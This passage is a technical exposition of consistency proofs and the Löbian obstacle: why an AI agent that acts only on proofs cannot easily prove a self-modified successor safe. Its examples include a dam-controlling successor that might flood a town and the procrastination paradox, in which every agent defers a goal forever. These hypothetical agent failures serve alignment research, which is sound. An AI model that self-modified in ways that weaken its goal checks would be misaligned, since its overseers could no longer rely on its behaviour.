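Horsten quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge's remark about the consistency of arithmetic that "no proof of it adds significantly to the ground for our belief". This is clearest when the proof uses a theory that contains the one in doubt. Suppose someone doubts that PA is consistent, and a friend shows her the proof of Con(PA) in ZFC. Since Con(PA) is a Π₁ sentence, the proof shows that it is true if ZFC is consistent. But she already knew this, because ZFC proves everything PA proves. The proof gives her no new reason to believe that PA is consistent, and any reason she has to suspect a contradiction in PA is also a reason to suspect one in ZFC.

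Gentzen's proof can do more, because PRA with induction up to ε₀ does not contain PA, and it is far from obvious beforehand that a contradiction in PA would lead to one in this theory. Someone who distrusts PA's induction for complicated formulas, but finds induction along ε₀ convincing for simple ones, gains a reason to believe Con(PA). The conclusion is still no more certain than the induction principle behind it. Brauer makes a similar point about Zermelo set theory, which ZFC proves consistent. If the axiom of replacement, which ZFC adds, is less certain than Zermelo's axioms, the proof cannot make their consistency certain.

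A soundness proof in a stronger theory can also expose a misstated rule. Finding such errors was one purpose of Harrison's work on HOL Light.

Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, connects the question to a dispute about whether seeing my hands can justify believing in an external world. Conservatives say that my experience supports the belief that I have hands only if I already have some warrant for believing in the world. Liberals say that I only need to have no reason for doubt. Zicchetti argues that soundness arguments are cogent on the liberal view but not on the conservative one. Neither view is much help to someone with a specific reason to suspect T, because that reason also counts against the argument's premises.

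Consistency proofs can also explain why a theory is consistent, even if nobody doubted that it was. The proof in ZFC shows that PA is consistent because its axioms are all true in some structure. Gentzen's proof shows how much induction is needed to prove PA consistent. It uses induction up to ε₀, and PA can already prove induction up to any smaller ordinal.

### Willard's self-verifying theories

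Some weaker theories can prove their own consistency. In a 2001 paper, Dan Willard described theories of arithmetic that use subtraction and division as basic operations. They can express "x times y is z" and prove particular cases, such as 3 × 4 = 12. They do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that any two numbers have a product.

The usual argument for the second derivability condition joins two proofs. Łełyk and Nicolai explain that joining two strings of symbols produces a code roughly as large as the product of their codes. A theory that cannot prove that products always exist therefore cannot carry out the argument.

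The result also depends on what counts as a proof. If they don't assume that multiplication is total, Willard's theories can prove that no *semantic tableau* derives a contradiction from their axioms. Tableaux are proofs that break sentences into their parts and never use modus ponens. To prove the same about ordinary proofs, which do use it, the theories must also stop assuming that addition is total. Willard (2011) reports in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* that the tableau result fails if integer multiplication is assumed to be total, but can still hold if a generalised form of a computer's floating-point multiplication is.

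These theories prove their own consistency only because Willard adds an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard proved, in a stronger theory, that the weaker theories remain consistent. That proof is the evidence for their consistency, and the axiom itself gives a doubter no reason to believe it. The theories also do not prove their own reflection principle.

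### Artemov's scheme

Sergei Artemov keeps PA as it is and changes how one states its consistency. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, C(x)". In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he argues that consistency is really the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. He says Con(PA) is stronger because in some models of PA its quantifier also covers non-standard elements, which do not code real proofs.

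If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by calculation. Artemov wants one finite proof that deals with the whole series. What he calls a selector proof consists of a computable function s and a proof in PA that

for every x, s(x) codes a proof in PA of C(x).

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, constructs s by adapting the method PA uses to prove that its finite parts are sound. Given a derivation d, s picks a partial definition of truth that covers every formula in d, and outputs a proof that each line of d is true in this sense and that d therefore does not end in 0 = 1. PA can prove that this procedure always works. The result is compatible with Gödel's theorem, since PA still does not prove Con(PA). Artemov accepts this but rejects the usual conclusion that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

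The main difficulty is that a much simpler function also works. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the function outputs the calculation showing this. If x does, PA is inconsistent, so the function derives C(x) from the contradiction. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that this works for a wide range of theories, whether or not they are consistent. Artemov excludes such functions as "gerrymandered". He requires a selector to come from a genuine informal argument for consistency, and uses the formal proof to check that the argument needs nothing beyond PA.

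But the partial-truth construction is not very selective either. Grobner extends it to ZF set theory and to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA and has computer-checkable axioms. One such theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), which therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency and also proves that it is inconsistent. The theorem does not assume consistency, so it even covers PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. We find the argument convincing for PA because we believe PA's axioms are true, a belief that a doubter does not share.

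Artemov answers that the traditional approach also relies on informal judgement, because one must decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's version does not. The comparison is fair, but once we agree on what Con(PA) means, any proof of it in a sound theory establishes that PA is consistent. With a selector proof, we must also judge whether the reasoning behind the selector is sound.

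A short argument shows how much a selector proof establishes. Let F(x) be any property that a computer can check, and suppose PA proves that, for every x, s(x) codes a proof of F(x).

1. Working in PA, suppose that F fails for some x.
2. Then PA proves ¬F(x) by calculation. It also proves F(x), because s(x) codes a proof of it. So PA is inconsistent.
3. PA therefore proves Con(PA) → "for every x, F(x)".

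So PA has a selector proof for F only if PA+1 proves the general statement. When F is C, the implication in line 3 is Con(PA) → Con(PA), which is trivial without Artemov's construction. The argument also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA+1, a limit that Kurahashi and Sinclaire pointed out to Artemov in 2019. Such a proof would let PA+1 prove its own consistency.

Selector proofs can still be informative about other theories. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows that PA has selector proofs of consistency for some slightly stronger theories, formed by adding weakened "slow" consistency statements to PA. Artemov also uses a lemma of Gadsby's to identify which selector proofs Gödel's theorem forbids. If every proof that the selector s produces used axioms from one fixed finite part of PA, PA could apply reflection for that part and derive Con(PA).

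Artemov concludes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. He adds that PA has selector proofs of its own reflection principle, read as a series of statements. For each number n and sentence φ, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". But to use this, the mathematician with the proof checker needs the number n, which amounts to having the proof. If she learns from the checker only that some proof exists, she has only □φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ.

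## The Löbian obstacle for agents that must prove their successors safe

The mathematician with the proof checker can usually ask to see the proof, but an agent deciding whether to build a successor can't, because the successor will find its proofs after the agent has decided. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents in this position in a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI introduced the draft in *New Research Page and Two New Articles* as an explanation of one of the key open problems on the institute's agenda.

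An agent design "tiles" when an agent approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, and so on. Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) defines tiling more generally. A set of properties tiles if, when both an agent and its successor have them, self-modification is guaranteed not to change them. The successor is usually the same agent at a later time, so the problem also arises for an agent that only wants to edit its own code.

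### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent will rewrite itself a thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals. The goals then have about a 37% chance of surviving all the rewrites. In his post announcing the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky gives this kind of accumulated risk as the reason for studying proofs. If a theory's axioms are true, so are all its theorems, and a thousand proofs are no riskier than one. He did not expect a realistic AI to work like the agents in the paper.

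The agent has a goal, a list of possible actions and a theory T, which contains PA and a description of the agent's surroundings. For each action b, let Do(b) be the sentence "b takes place", and let Safe(b) be the sentence

Do(b) → (the agent's goal comes true, or nothing important changes).

The agent follows one rule: perform b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in T.

The words "or nothing important changes" cover an agent that does nothing because it finds no proof. They also make the rule undemanding, since an agent that never acts satisfies it. The rule also doesn't rank actions, so the agent may take any action that passes. Yudkowsky considers this standard too weak, but an agent with limited computing power cannot always find the best action. The paper leaves open what the standard should be.

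One can think of the agent as a suggester that proposes actions and proofs by any method, and a verifier that checks the proofs and blocks any action without a valid proof. This division suits logic because further reasoning never invalidates a correct proof. It doesn't carry over directly to agents that act on probabilities, because further reasoning can lower the probability that an action is good.

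### What the agent must prove about its successor

Building a successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof in T of Safe(build). Suppose the successor follows the same rule as the agent, but with a theory U, which may be T. The natural argument for Safe(build) goes as follows.

1. If the agent builds the successor, then for every action b, the successor performs b only if □_U Safe(b). T can prove this from the successor's code, which contains the rule.
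2. For every b, □_U Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. So if the agent builds the successor, every action the successor performs is safe. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. By the definition of Safe, each of those actions makes the goal come true or changes nothing important.
5. If the successor performs no action at all, nothing important changes. The agent must check this separately.
6. Safe(build), from lines 4 and 5.

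Line 2 is the reflection principle for U, restricted to sentences of the form Safe(b). By the argument about stronger theories, if T can prove that U contains T, then T proves □_U Safe(b) → Safe(b) only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent therefore cannot use the argument containing line 2 to approve a successor that reasons in T or anything stronger. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

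For example, suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and has the goal of keeping the town below dry. Its successor is already running, and the program must decide whether to leave the successor in charge. The successor also uses T, and it will open every gate at once if T proves that this is safe. Both programs have the information that opening every gate would flood the town. Since the town stays dry only if the successor never does this, "opening every gate is safe" is equivalent in T to "the successor never opens every gate".

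Let D be the sentence "the successor opens every gate". The successor does so exactly when T proves the action safe, so T proves D ↔ □¬D. D is therefore the sentence "I am refutable" from the table of fixed points, which is equivalent to □⊥. So T proves that the successor will flood the town if and only if T is inconsistent. To rule out the flood, the first program would have to prove that T is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem.

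If T is sound, everything the successor proves safe is safe, so an engineer who trusts T can conclude that the town will stay dry. The agent cannot use this argument, because it may act only on what T proves, and T does not prove its own soundness.

The obstacle affects even changes that do not change the verifier. Suppose the agent wants to install a faster suggester and keep the rest of its code, so that the same verifier will check every proposal. To approve the new version, the agent must still prove that whatever passes the verifier is safe, which is line 2 with T in place of U.

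### The loss of strength over generations

Löb's theorem does allow the agent to approve successors that use weaker theories. How long can a series of such agents continue?

Suppose the goal is that nothing forbidden ever happens, in a world simple enough for a computer to simulate. Safe(b) is then a Π₁ sentence, and a consistency statement is enough to justify trust in proofs of Π₁ sentences. An agent that uses PA+3 can prove that PA+2 is consistent, so it can prove line 2 for a successor that uses PA+2. Each successor's theory is one level weaker, so this can happen three times before the theory is PA itself.

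| Generation | Theory | Strongest theory in the tower that its successor may use | Consistency statement it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | PA+3 | PA+2 | none |
| Second | PA+2 | PA+1 | Con(PA+2) |
| Third | PA+1 | PA | Con(PA+1) |
| Fourth | PA | none | Con(PA) |

The fourth agent can still approve a weaker successor, because PA proves reflection for each of its own finite parts. For example, it could approve one that used only PA's first million axioms, but that successor could not approve another that used the same million. For goals that are not Π₁, each level of the tower has to add reflection for the level below instead of consistency, and the count is the same.

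Each generation may still search for proofs more quickly and inventively than the last, even though its theory is weaker. But the range of actions that the agents can ever justify shrinks. Suppose a trusted proof checker reports that PA proves some action b safe, without showing the proof. The third agent can act on the report, because PA+1 proves □_PA Safe(b) → Safe(b). The fourth agent in general cannot, and must find the proof itself.

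Starting from a stronger theory only delays the point at which the agent runs out of levels. An agent that starts with PA+1,000,000 and modifies itself once a second, giving up one level each time, reaches PA in less than twelve days. An agent that starts with PA+ω, the theory that combines PA+n for every finite n, can make the series of successors arbitrarily long, because PA+ω proves each PA+n consistent. But it must choose a particular n for its first successor, and the series is finite from there. The same happens from any higher ordinal, since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

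Tiling requires a series of agents that can continue indefinitely, with each agent at least as able to justify its actions as the one before. The tower of theories doesn't provide this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the descent but said these only partly resolve the underlying puzzle.

### Successors whose choices the agent cannot predict

The argument for Safe(build) deliberately refers to "every action b" of the successor, never to a particular action. In the paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an agent must reason abstractly about a smarter successor, since an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and they call reliable reasoning under this limit Vingean reflection.

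Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe it would choose moves that tended to win. The corresponding formal rule is that an agent may refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers such as "for every b".

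Fallenstein and Soares say that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect the principle. In that model, an agent works out the consequences of each action before choosing one, and the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor will do. An agent that uses proofs can instead establish a general fact about its successor without knowing what the successor will choose. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to act only on proofs, but they regard formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched tiling results for agents that do maximise expected utility.

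The obstacle disappears if we drop the demand. Suppose the dam program's successor has one decision to make tomorrow, the program is given tomorrow's water level in advance, and the successor will search for proofs for only a limited time. The program can then run the successor's code ahead of time. In that run, the successor finds a proof of Safe(open gate 2), opens gate 2 and stops.

Calculating this run in T proves that the successor will open gate 2 and do nothing else. The program also has the successor's proof, and since that proof is in T, the program can use its conclusion directly. Safe(build) then follows without line 2, so Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument.

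If the successor uses a stronger theory U, the program can still run the successor in advance, but the proof the successor finds may depend on axioms that T lacks. The program must then find its own proof in T that opening gate 2 is safe, and such a proof may not exist.

Either way, the program has already done all the successor's reasoning, so it could open gate 2 itself. The method also fails when the successor must handle infinitely many possibilities, such as different sensor readings. For each reading, T can prove by calculation that the successor's response is safe, but because of the gap Weaver described, T cannot generally conclude that the response to every reading is safe.

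Unpredictable choices don't cause trouble on their own, however. If the gates are so small that the town stays dry whichever of them the successor opens, the program can prove that every possible action is safe, so it doesn't need to know which one the successor will choose, or why. The obstacle arises when some actions would be harmful and the only reason to expect the successor to avoid them is that it acts on proofs.

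### The chocolate problem

A small puzzle shows the difficulty without a description of the physical world. It comes from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it. A program X must answer one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of a program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. To avoid questions about computing time, the puzzle gives X an oracle that correctly determines whether PA proves any given sentence, which no ordinary program could do.

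Cousin_it gives three simple programs that win. All of them always accept chocolate, and they differ only in the successors they accept:

- **Loner** accepts no successor.
- **Copier** accepts Y only if Y has exactly the same source code as Copier.
- **Prover** accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner.

(The names are new to this report.) Loner wins by accepting no successors. Copier allows an endless series of them, but it rejects a copy of itself with even one variable renamed. Prover comes closest to what the puzzle requires, because it judges a program by its behaviour and can accept successors written in very different ways. If PA is sound, Prover is a winner, because every program it accepts is a winner.

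Prover accepts a copy of itself only if PA proves that Prover is a winner. James Payor works through whether it does in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), beginning with a more careful definition of "winner". He considers every finite chain of programs that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next. X is a winner if every program in every such chain accepts chocolate. This avoids the circularity of defining a winner as a program that accepts chocolate and accepts only winners. Let Win(X) be the sentence of arithmetic that states that X is a winner.

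With this definition, PA proves that X is a winner if and only if X accepts chocolate and every Y that X accepts is a winner. Let Refuser be a program that answers no to both questions.

1. Prover always accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when □Win(Y). PA therefore proves that Win(Prover) is equivalent to "for every Y, □Win(Y) → Win(Y)".
2. Suppose that PA proves Win(Prover). Taking Y to be Refuser, PA also proves □Win(Refuser) → Win(Refuser).
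3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Win(Refuser).
4. But PA can check by calculation that Refuser turns down chocolate, so it also proves ¬Win(Refuser). PA is therefore inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, it does not prove that Prover is a winner, and Prover rejects a copy of itself. PA refutes Win(Refuser), so □Win(Refuser) → Win(Refuser) is equivalent in PA to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). To prove that Prover will never hand over to a program that refuses chocolate, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency.

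Prover does accept Loner and Copier. Loner has no successors, and for Copier, PA can prove by induction on the length of the chain that every later program is an exact copy and accepts chocolate. Prover can therefore hand over to a program that rejects the slightest change to its code, but not to one that uses Prover's own, more flexible standard. Switching to a stronger theory doesn't help, because a version of Prover that looks for proofs in PA+1 would have to prove Con(PA+1) before accepting its own copy.

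Payor suspects that the trouble comes from requiring a single proof of fixed length to guarantee that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. He works through a fix that someone called Giles suggested 13 years earlier, which requires only a proof that each later successor will come with a proof of its own.

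## Logical ways round the obstacle

Payor's fix is one of the latest in a series that began with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. Löb's theorem still holds in all of them. Some change the theory in which the agents reason, and others change what an agent has to prove about its successor.

### Theories that descend without end

An agent that starts with PA+3 runs out of levels after three successors. Herreshoff looked for a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on that has no bottom level, in which each theory proves the next one sound and none has to prove its own soundness. The obvious definition of Tₙ adds to PA the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, where □ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁.

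Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let I be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves I. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. By its extra axioms, Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So every Tₙ is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves "if PA proves I, then I".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.

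Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, gets the same result from a more general theorem, due mainly to Will Sawin. A circular definition of this kind fixes its theories uniquely, up to provable equivalence. The theory that proves everything satisfies the definition, so it is the only solution.

Step 2 needs PA to prove a general statement, that *every* Tₙ proves the next theory consistent. Herreshoff's repair makes each case provable and the general statement unprovable. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZFC", and let the axioms of Tₙ beyond PA be

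ψ(n) → (□φ → φ),

with □ again standing for provability in Tₙ₊₁. For any particular n, PA proves ψ(n) by calculation, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. But "for every n, ψ(n)" is Con(ZFC), which PA cannot prove, so step 2 no longer goes through inside PA.

The guard ψ has to refer to a theory stronger than PA. If ψ were about proofs in PA, Weaver's argument about proofs of 0 = 1 would show that PA proves "for every n, PA proves ψ(n)", and the contradiction would return.

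Logicians already knew of such sequences. Haim Gaifman once asked whether a program could list consistent theories each of which proves the next one consistent. According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), Harvey Friedman, Smorynski and Solovay showed that a program can, but that PA never proves that every theory in such a list proves the next one consistent. The four steps above prove the second half of their theorem. Łełyk and Walsh also present a sequence by Albert Visser that uses the same kind of guard as Herreshoff's.

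Herreshoff's theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are not sound. Each proves that ZFC is inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that every Tₙ proves ¬Con(ZFC). Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ¬Con(ZFC). If we assume Con(ZFC) inside Tₙ, the guard holds, so Tₙ can infer ¬Con(ZFC) from its provability in Tₙ₊₁. This contradicts the assumption, so Tₙ proves ¬Con(ZFC). The argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if PA proves "every Tₙ proves ¬Con(ZFC)", then every Tₙ does prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every Tₙ proves ¬Con(ZFC).

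At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sequence of sound theories by weakening the requirements. In the version Fallenstein wrote up in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁). The proof that these theories are consistent is short.

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the first number that codes a proof of ⊥ in ZFC. PA refutes ψ(n), so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing, and Tₙ is just PA. Then Tₙ₋₁ is PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ is PA+2, and T₀ is PA+n. ZFC proves all of these consistent.
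2. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Put the other way round, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
3. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and use step 2 to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. A theory that proves an inconsistent theory consistent is itself inconsistent, so T₁, T₂ and all the rest are consistent as well.

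Every extra axiom is therefore true, so the theories are sound. Letting ψ(n) refer to proofs in T₀ instead avoids relying on ZFC. The consistency of the whole sequence then depends only on the consistency of the theories PA+n.

Each Tₙ is still slightly stronger than Tₙ₊₁, because it proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). But every theory in the sequence contains PA, and Fallenstein adds that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a measure of strength that is ε₀ for PA. This is because the ordinal never rises along the sequence and can fall only finitely many times.

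However, Tₙ can rely on Tₙ₊₁ only for Π₁ sentences, since consistency justifies nothing more. This is enough for an agent whose goal is that the town never floods. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) extends this approach to agents that collect rewards over time, provided that later rewards count for less and less and that a computer can calculate all the quantities. "Plan a earns at least as much as plan b" then means that, for all numbers s and t, the reward from a in its first s steps, plus the largest possible reward after step s, is at least the reward from b in its first t steps. Each case is a finite calculation, so the comparison is Π₁.

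Łełyk and Walsh report that a program can list a sequence of theories that are all sound for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this check", with each theory proving that the next is sound for them. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list such a sequence for sentences with one more alternation of quantifiers. For sequences too complicated for any program to list, how much soundness each theory can prove of the next depends on how one describes the sequence in the language of its theories.

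### An unspecified number of levels

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains a second construction, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same theory. The language of this theory, T_κ, has an extra constant κ. It names a natural number, and no axiom settles which one. For every formula φ, T_κ has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

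One can think of κ as the number of remaining levels of trust. An agent uses up one level when it relies on a proof, and it never learns how many it had.

T_κ is consistent, because the ordinary natural numbers satisfy its axioms whatever value κ takes. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. Suppose the axioms hold when κ is n. Then anything T_κ proves is true when κ is n. This is what the axioms require when κ is n+1, so they hold in that case too.

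When φ is ⊥, the axiom becomes κ > 0 → Con(T_κ). T_κ cannot prove κ > 0, because κ might be 0, so it does not prove its own consistency and does not conflict with Löb's theorem.

The agents can use the theory only if their goal mentions κ. Suppose the program that controls the dam acts only on a proof in T_κ that its action will keep the town dry for κ days, starting today. The program considers handing control tomorrow to a successor with the same theory and the same rule. If κ is 0, the program has nothing to prove. If κ is more than 0, the successor will act only on a proof in T_κ that the town will stay dry for κ days from tomorrow. From this, the axiom lets the program conclude that the town will stay dry for κ−1 days from tomorrow. If the handover causes no flood today, adding today makes up for the lost day, so the town will stay dry for κ days from today, which is what the program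 had to prove.

Since the axioms hold for every value of κ, anyone who trusts PA can conclude that the town will stay dry for any number of days, but the agents themselves cannot. They also gain little from reports about sentences that don't mention κ. If a proof checker reports that T_κ proves the twin prime conjecture, the agents can conclude only that if κ > 0, the conjecture is true. It is also hard to say what an agent that accepts T_κ believes, since κ doesn't correspond to anything in its surroundings.

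### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that would make terrible decisions if it had a theory that let each agent trust the next one completely. Its only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. Each day, the agent either presses the button or leaves it to the next day's agent, which has the same code. It presses unless it finds a proof that waiting will also lead to a press.

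If today's agent waits, tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will press it. Today's agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that some agent will press the button in either case and that it can wait. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button, although each has proved that one will.

Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox. The reasoning uses hardly any logic beyond trust in the successor's conclusions, so Fallenstein and Soares expect versions of it to affect agents that do not use formal proofs. A post on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that two probabilistic proposals fail in the same way.

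Herreshoff's sequence does not avoid the paradox. His Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ for every sentence, including "some later agent presses the button", so all the agents wait if they have enough time to find the proofs. This does not lead to a contradiction, because the theories are unsound anyway and can prove false sentences about the button as well as about ZFC.

Fallenstein's sound sequence avoids the procrastination paradox because "some later agent presses the button" is not a Π₁ sentence, so an agent cannot rely on its successor's proof of it. T_κ also avoids the paradox. The natural numbers with κ = 0 satisfy its axioms, so every theorem that does not mention κ is true, as long as the agent's description of its surroundings is true. The agents therefore cannot all prove that the button will be pressed if it never is.

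An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot trust its successor at all, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox. A deadline would also solve it. If only a press before noon counts, the last agent before noon has no successor to leave the button to. Rewards that shrink with delay may have a similar effect, because the reward after a very long delay is then almost zero, nearly the same as if no agent ever presses the button.

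### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver attended the same workshop in December 2013 and began with an easier problem, in which a machine is in the position of the mathematician with the proof checker. The machine may act once it has proved φ, but its assistant reports only □φ.

One could let □φ license whatever φ licenses. Weaver points out that this does not cover every case. The machine might prove "φ or □φ" without proving either part. If φ is a general statement "for every n, χ(n)", the machine might prove only that each χ(n) has a proof. Deleting every □ before deciding what a sentence licenses would license too much. PA proves that if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

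Weaver's solution adds a new predicate for assertibility. Let Wφ mean that φ is assertible, i.e. that some argument gives a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not the argument fits into a particular formal system. His axioms let W pass through "and", "or" and "for every" in both directions. For example, "φ or χ" is assertible exactly when φ is or χ is. From W(φ → χ) and Wφ one may infer Wχ. A further axiom scheme, which he calls capture, is

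φ → Wφ.

The converse, Wφ → φ, is not an axiom. Weaver considers it circular, because it would imply that all justifications are sound, including those that use it. He also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain W.

The liar sentence shows why both omissions matter. Let L be equivalent to ¬WL. If L holds, then ¬WL holds, but capture also gives WL, so ¬L follows. Adding the principle WL → L would then give ¬WL, which is equivalent to L, so we would have a contradiction. Adding excluded middle for WL instead would give W⊥, which is almost as bad. Without either, the argument ends at ¬L.

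Suppose we extend a theory S that contains PA by adding W with its axioms, and then one more axiom stating that all these axioms are assertible. The extended theory proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It already proves that, for every n, it has a proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and since W's axioms make a general statement assertible when all its instances are, the consistency statement is assertible too.

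Löb's theorem does not apply, because the theory proves □φ → Wφ but not □φ → φ. Weaver adds a rule that Wφ licenses any action that φ licenses. The assistant's report of a proof then licenses the same actions as the proof itself. Proving "φ or □φ" is also enough, since each disjunct implies Wφ. If S is sound, the extended theory never proves Wφ for a false arithmetical sentence φ, so someone who trusts S can trust the rule. Consistency would not be enough, because if S is PA + ¬Con(PA), the extended theory proves W(0 = 1).

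The rule covers an assistant that only reports theorems, but a successor that acts is harder to handle because the first agent must vouch for all the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver's solution, which he describes as nonstandard, adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent needs a proof that its action leads to the goal with κ₁ copies of W in front, the second needs one with κ₂ copies, and so on. When the second agent acts, the theory has proved that the action leads to the goal with κ₂ copies. By the theorem above, this implication is assertible, which adds one more W and makes κ₁ copies. The first agent may therefore switch on the second.

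Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms, so the whole list is consistent. But they can't satisfy the whole list, because they would have to decrease forever. The constants can therefore only name non-standard elements, like those in models of PA + ¬Con(PA).

The procrastination paradox also seems to apply to this version. An agent that leaves the button to its successor can prove that the successor will either press it or be permitted to wait, and the criterion is met in both cases. Because nothing removes the copies of W, the theory never has to prove that an agent presses the button, and every agent may wait. Weaver's weaker kind of trust works well for theorems, but an agent that trusts its successors in this way may certify a goal that they never reach.

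### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related idea in HOL4, a proof assistant that uses the same logic as Harrison's HOL Light. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. It could require every update to leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, as Copier does in the chocolate problem. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a mechanism that accepts any update with a proof of safety, including updates that change the mechanism.

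Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before, above the infinite set of individuals that HOL starts with. The system installs v only if it receives a proof in HOL of

for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

HOL cannot prove that what such a proof proves is true, but it can show that L(t+1) implies that there is a set large enough to serve as a model of HOL in which L(t) is true. Anything HOL proves is true in that model, so Safe(t, v) is true there. Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves that Safe means the same inside the model as outside. So if v comes with the required proof, L(t+1) implies Safe(t, v).

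Someone must verify directly that the first version, v₀, behaves safely before any update. To show that it is safe for t+1 updates, assume L(t+1). Every version that v₀ would install is then safe for t updates, so v₀ is safe for t+1. This proves "for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v₀)", which is the same sentence that must be proved for an update. A later version can therefore keep the same mechanism and justify it by the same argument. As with parametric polymorphism, each generation uses up one level of trust and must be safe for one fewer update. The name comes from the proof's use of a slightly different model for each t.

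No theory proves its own reflection principle in this construction, because the assumption outside the proof is always one cardinal stronger than the assumption inside it. To conclude unconditionally that v₀ is safe, one must accept L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a suitable model if ZFC is extended with a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption but a common one in set theory. That is a lot to assume to show that one file is safe, and the statement about the file may well be Π₁.

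The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. It proves reflection principles, and Fallenstein and Kumar left a working self-modifying system for later. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says that the implementation ran into difficulties that had not been apparent in the theory, mostly because statements in HOL can contain variables that range over types. For example, a statement that mentions the type in which the model is built cannot be copied into the model, because that type would have to be smaller than itself.

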